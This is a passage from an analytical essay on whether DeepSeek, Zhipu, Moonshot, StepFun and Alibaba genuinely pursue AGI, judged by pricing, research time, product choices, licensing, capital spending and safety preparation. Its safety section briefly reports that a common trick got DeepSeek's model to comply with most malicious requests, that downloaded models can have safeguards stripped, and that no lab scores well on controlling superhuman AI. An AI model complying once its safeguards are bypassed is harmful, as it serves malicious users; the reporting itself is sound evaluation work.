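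Liang also gave investors a commercial reason for this restraint. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them, but he thinks the ten-month rule leaves other companies no profit in doing so. If DeepSeek spends 100 yuan on hardware and collects 600 over five years, another company that needs 400 yuan of hardware for the same output might earn nothing after paying for electricity and staff. If DeepSeek doubled its prices to collect 1,200, the other company could charge 900 and take DeepSeek's customers.

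Total demand for the model might hold up if the price doubled, but DeepSeek could lose much of that demand to other companies selling the same model. DeepSeek can publish its models and still earn money from them partly because its prices are low, so Liang is probably giving up less than he thinks by keeping them low.

### Free time and neglected products

ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's management tries to limit required tasks to half of employees' working time. Researchers can spend the other half on their own ideas, when computing power is available. The company sets no performance targets, and people rarely work overtime. In an earlier interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Liang said anyone with a good idea could use the training clusters at any time.

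Letting staff test their own ideas on the cluster uses computing time that DeepSeek, which is short of chips, could use for products. Free time alone is weak evidence that a company is pursuing AGI, since Google long let engineers work on their own projects for a fifth of their time and got products out of it. But the practice fits Liang's view that continual learning needs ideas more than chips, since he can't schedule when someone will have the right idea.

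Data labelling occupied half of the core researchers in May. If this was part of their required work, much of the company's directed effort was going into improving current models, which a product company would also do.

DeepSeek's treatment of its products is better evidence. In early 2025, R1 brought its chatbot many new users, but the company made no special effort to keep them. At one point it considered closing its consumer products, though Liang said the users couldn't be driven away. It also chose not to improve many existing products. Liang compared the consumer and business markets of the time to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon.

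The publication Elsewhere, which collected Liang's remarks, reports that only a few people maintain the service through which developers pay to use DeepSeek's models, with no sales or customer service staff. DeepSeek also treats hallucinations as a product problem that it will work on but not prioritize. This suggests that it cares more about what comes later than about its current products.

DeepSeek may have given up less than it seems by neglecting its app, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had far more money to spend on attracting users. It might have competed for those users and lost, wasting its chips. Still, most companies in its position would have tried. DeepSeek does give attention to coding agents, which are both a product and something Liang's researchers need.

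### The criticism on 36Kr

A commentary on the Chinese business site 36Kr in July 2026 attacked the picture of Liang as a founder who doesn't care about money. The critic said that Liang has a profitable hedge fund, that ownership of DeepSeek is concentrated in his hands, and that the company has no nonprofit structure to hold it to its mission.

All three have some merit. Liang has a profitable hedge fund, so he can afford to turn down income that another founder would need. Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth rose by about $19 billion after the first round, more than six times what he had put in. No charter or outside board protects the mission, so it depends on Liang continuing to want it. The commentary on kuber.studio adds that restraint is easy when export controls already limit how many chips a company can buy.

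The best reply, from the same commentary, is that DeepSeek was already behaving this way before it had investors to impress. When Waves interviewed Liang in 2024, DeepSeek was the only one of seven major Chinese model start-ups to concentrate on research without consumer apps, according to ChinaTalk's translation. It was also the only one that hadn't raised capital, and Liang was funding the research himself.

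The commentator also argues that Liang's answers are too consistent for him to have made them up over four hours. This is less convincing because Liang had three years to prepare them and AI tidied the transcript.

High-Flyer's spending before DeepSeek is less clear evidence of an AGI goal. According to 于, it spent about 200 million yuan on its first supercomputer, which had 1,100 chips, and 1 billion yuan on its second two years later. This was a large investment in AI for a hedge fund, but High-Flyer also used AI to trade, so the supercomputers could have been worth buying for that alone.

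The lack of a nonprofit is a weaker objection. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and still became very commercial, and after its restructuring in October 2025 the nonprofit held about 26% of the shares. A nonprofit might have restrained Liang somewhat, but its absence doesn't tell us what he believes.

The three points are reasons to doubt that Liang is selfless, but not that he believes in AGI. A founder who wanted to become the richest person alive would have good reason to pursue AGI if he thought he could build it, and Liang told investors he had no doubt that AGI would be enormously valuable. The reply is a stronger defence of his belief in AGI than of his indifference to money.

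### Zhipu's research budget

Zhipu's spending is easier to check because it has published accounts. According to its prospectus, it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, seven times its revenue. In the first half of 2025 it spent 1.6 billion, more than eight times its revenue of 191 million. Most of the money went on computing, and about three quarters of employees worked in research and development.

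A company that wanted a quick profit wouldn't spend so much more than it earns. But Zhipu's ratio of spending to revenue exaggerates its commitment to AGI, because training a competitive model costs about the same however many companies buy it. A firm with few customers will spend many times its revenue even if it only wants to sell a good chatbot.

Zhipu earned about 85% of its 2024 revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. A bank or government office might want this to keep its records private. The work pays for research, but each installation takes engineers away from that research, and the data stays with the customer. These installations do little to bring Zhipu closer to a machine that learns for itself.

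Zhipu's subscription for programmers fits its goals better. Tang Jie wants agents that can finish very long tasks, and programming gives the company a way to train and test them. The subscription also has obvious commercial value, so it can't show whether Zhipu cares more about AGI or revenue.

### Moonshot's products

Moonshot hasn't published accounts, so outsiders can't compare its research spending with its revenue. The investment research firm Sacra estimates in *Moonshot AI* that annualised revenue grew from $200 million in April 2026 to $1 billion in August. Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. Its revenue comes from subscriptions and from developers who pay per token.

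In 2024 Moonshot advertised its Kimi chatbot heavily and tried two entertainment apps abroad, Ohai for role-play and Noisee for music videos. It dropped both apps that year, and cut its advertising sharply after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Moonshot then concentrated on its models. A company that only wanted users would also have had reason to do this, because R1 had just shown that a very good model could attract millions of them without advertising, so the change is not clear evidence of a return to research.

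By late 2026 Moonshot was again building a wide range of products. Kimi Work can read a folder of company reports and produce a presentation, and it comes with data on Chinese, Hong Kong and American shares. Moonshot has also assembled engineers to help business customers such as Kingsoft Cloud deploy its models. Liang, by contrast, gives low priority to agents for single industries such as finance.

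The two companies also license their open models differently. DeepSeek has published its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to them without paying DeepSeek. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates passes $20 million in any twelve months. Sacra cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3.

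Moonshot therefore behaves much more like an ordinary software company than DeepSeek does. Yang Zhilin said from the start that a popular product would help with AGI, so this isn't evidence that he is insincere. But his strategy would look nearly the same if he wanted only a successful product.

### StepFun's turn to devices

StepFun has moved furthest from its original plan. Phones have room for only small models, and phone makers want them to be fast, cheap and reliable. StepFun's engineers can do that work well without getting any closer to the world model on Jiang Daxin's roadmap. StepFun has also lost much of its video team, including people it would need to build that world model.

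Devices plausibly help StepFun pursue AGI. An agent on a phone has to read the screen, act and find out whether the action worked, which resembles the exploring phase in Jiang's account of AGI. Cars could supply richer data about the physical world. But StepFun would have to collect that data and train its main models on it. If the phone and car makers keep the data, StepFun gains little beyond revenue.

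The device business can't explain all of StepFun's spending. StepFun's two large funding rounds in 2026 raised roughly 22 billion yuan, about 18 times the revenue it expected that year. It also trained Step 5, which is far too large for a phone. Yin Qi may see devices as a way to pay for research that investors won't fund forever.

### Alibaba and ordinary cloud demand

Alibaba's three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan, which Eddie Wu later said it would exceed, dates from February 2025. The company's quarterly results show what it was spending around that time, in billions of yuan:

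| Quarter ending | Capital spending | Cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 31.8 | 31.7 |
| March 2025 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| June 2025 | 38.7 | 33.4 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 39.8 |

The plan works out to 31.7 billion yuan a quarter, and Alibaba spent almost exactly that on average. The 126.6 billion yuan total includes some spending outside AI and cloud computing, but Alibaba put the AI and cloud part at about 120 billion. Alibaba had already reached this pace in the quarter before it announced the plan, so the 380 billion yuan plan was a promise to keep spending at that level for three years. That is still a large commitment, since capital spending had been only about 17.5 billion yuan two quarters before the announcement.

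How much of this would Alibaba have spent without any belief in superintelligence? In the September quarter, cloud revenue was running at about 159 billion yuan a year and growing by 34%. If it kept growing at that rate for three years, it would reach:

159 × 1.34³ ≈ 383 billion yuan

That is 224 billion yuan more than at the start, so the 380 billion yuan plan would cost about 1.7 yuan for each additional yuan of yearly revenue. If the equipment lasts five years, that cost comes to 0.34 yuan a year, which leaves a reasonable amount of each additional yuan for electricity, staff and profit.

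If cloud revenue grew at 18%, the rate in the March quarter, it would rise by only about 102 billion yuan. The equipment would then cost 0.74 yuan a year for each additional yuan of revenue, and Alibaba would probably lose money on it. This rough calculation ignores the need to replace old servers and the fact that some of the new ones will serve Alibaba's own shopping sites. But it suggests that fast growth in cloud computing could justify the whole plan without AGI.

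Much of that growth comes from AI, but customers are renting chips and models for things AI can already do. Alibaba's spending would be a much better test of its beliefs if demand stopped growing, because a company that only wanted cloud revenue would then cut back, while one that expected ASI might keep building.

Wu's energy target isn't much more revealing. According to TechNode, Alibaba Cloud plans for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. That is growth of about 26% a year, slower than cloud revenue was growing when Wu announced the target. If chips became 30% more efficient each year, computing would grow about 138-fold over the ten years. That increase would be as useful to a cloud company whose customers run many more agents as to one pursuing ASI.

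### Preparing for danger

A company that expects machines to surpass people has good reason to plan how it will control them. Such planning would be better evidence of that belief than buying chips, because it is much less useful to a company that only wants a strong product. Elsewhere, it mainly takes the form of a safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

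Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Zhipu was the only one of the five firms among them. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within the limits they had set. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the testing organisation METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, which didn't include Zhipu or any of the other four firms.

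Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were among 17 companies that signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test their models for risks, set up safety teams and be more open, but they didn't agree on limits that would make them stop.

The firms do test and filter their models. Moonshot's researchers tried to get harmful answers from Kimi K2 and published the results. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that detect unsafe requests and replies. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, and rated the model itself about as safe as GPT-4o. But the American government's testing centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

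Most of this work concerns what a chatbot might say to its users. Chinese law requires companies to check public chatbots for prohibited content, so even a firm with no interest in AGI would have to do much of this work. Tang's July 2026 plan to tighten safety constraints as models get stronger is closer to what a firm expecting AGI would need, but so far it has only been announced.

The firms' lack of preparation for AGI is only weak evidence that they don't expect it. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers. Overall, DeepSeek and Zhipu got a D and Alibaba a D minus, compared with a C plus for Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot and StepFun weren't graded. But no company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. That includes Anthropic and OpenAI, which have talked about AGI for years, so a company can expect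 AGI without being ready for it.

The same caution applies to the silence about AGI's dangers that ChinaTalk noticed at Liang's investor meeting. His audience wanted to know about chips, especially Chinese ones, and apparently didn't ask about safety, though they could have. ChinaTalk also observes that he doesn't sound like he is racing against time. He may think dangerous AI is too far off to worry about, or he may not consider AI dangerous.

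His promise to keep publishing DeepSeek's models is harder to reconcile with a serious fear of AGI. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* that DeepSeek plans to release its strongest models openly and use the same ones internally. Once people have downloaded a model, DeepSeek can't take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards. If DeepSeek built and released a model that could do AI research on its own, anyone with enough chips could run it.

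In mid-2026, more than a thousand employees of Western AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. DeepSeek's absence from the list doesn't show its position, because the organisers didn't accept signatories from Chinese companies, according to kuber.studio. The commentator's claim that Liang wouldn't have wanted to sign anyway is a guess, but nothing in Liang's published remarks suggests that he wants to slow down.
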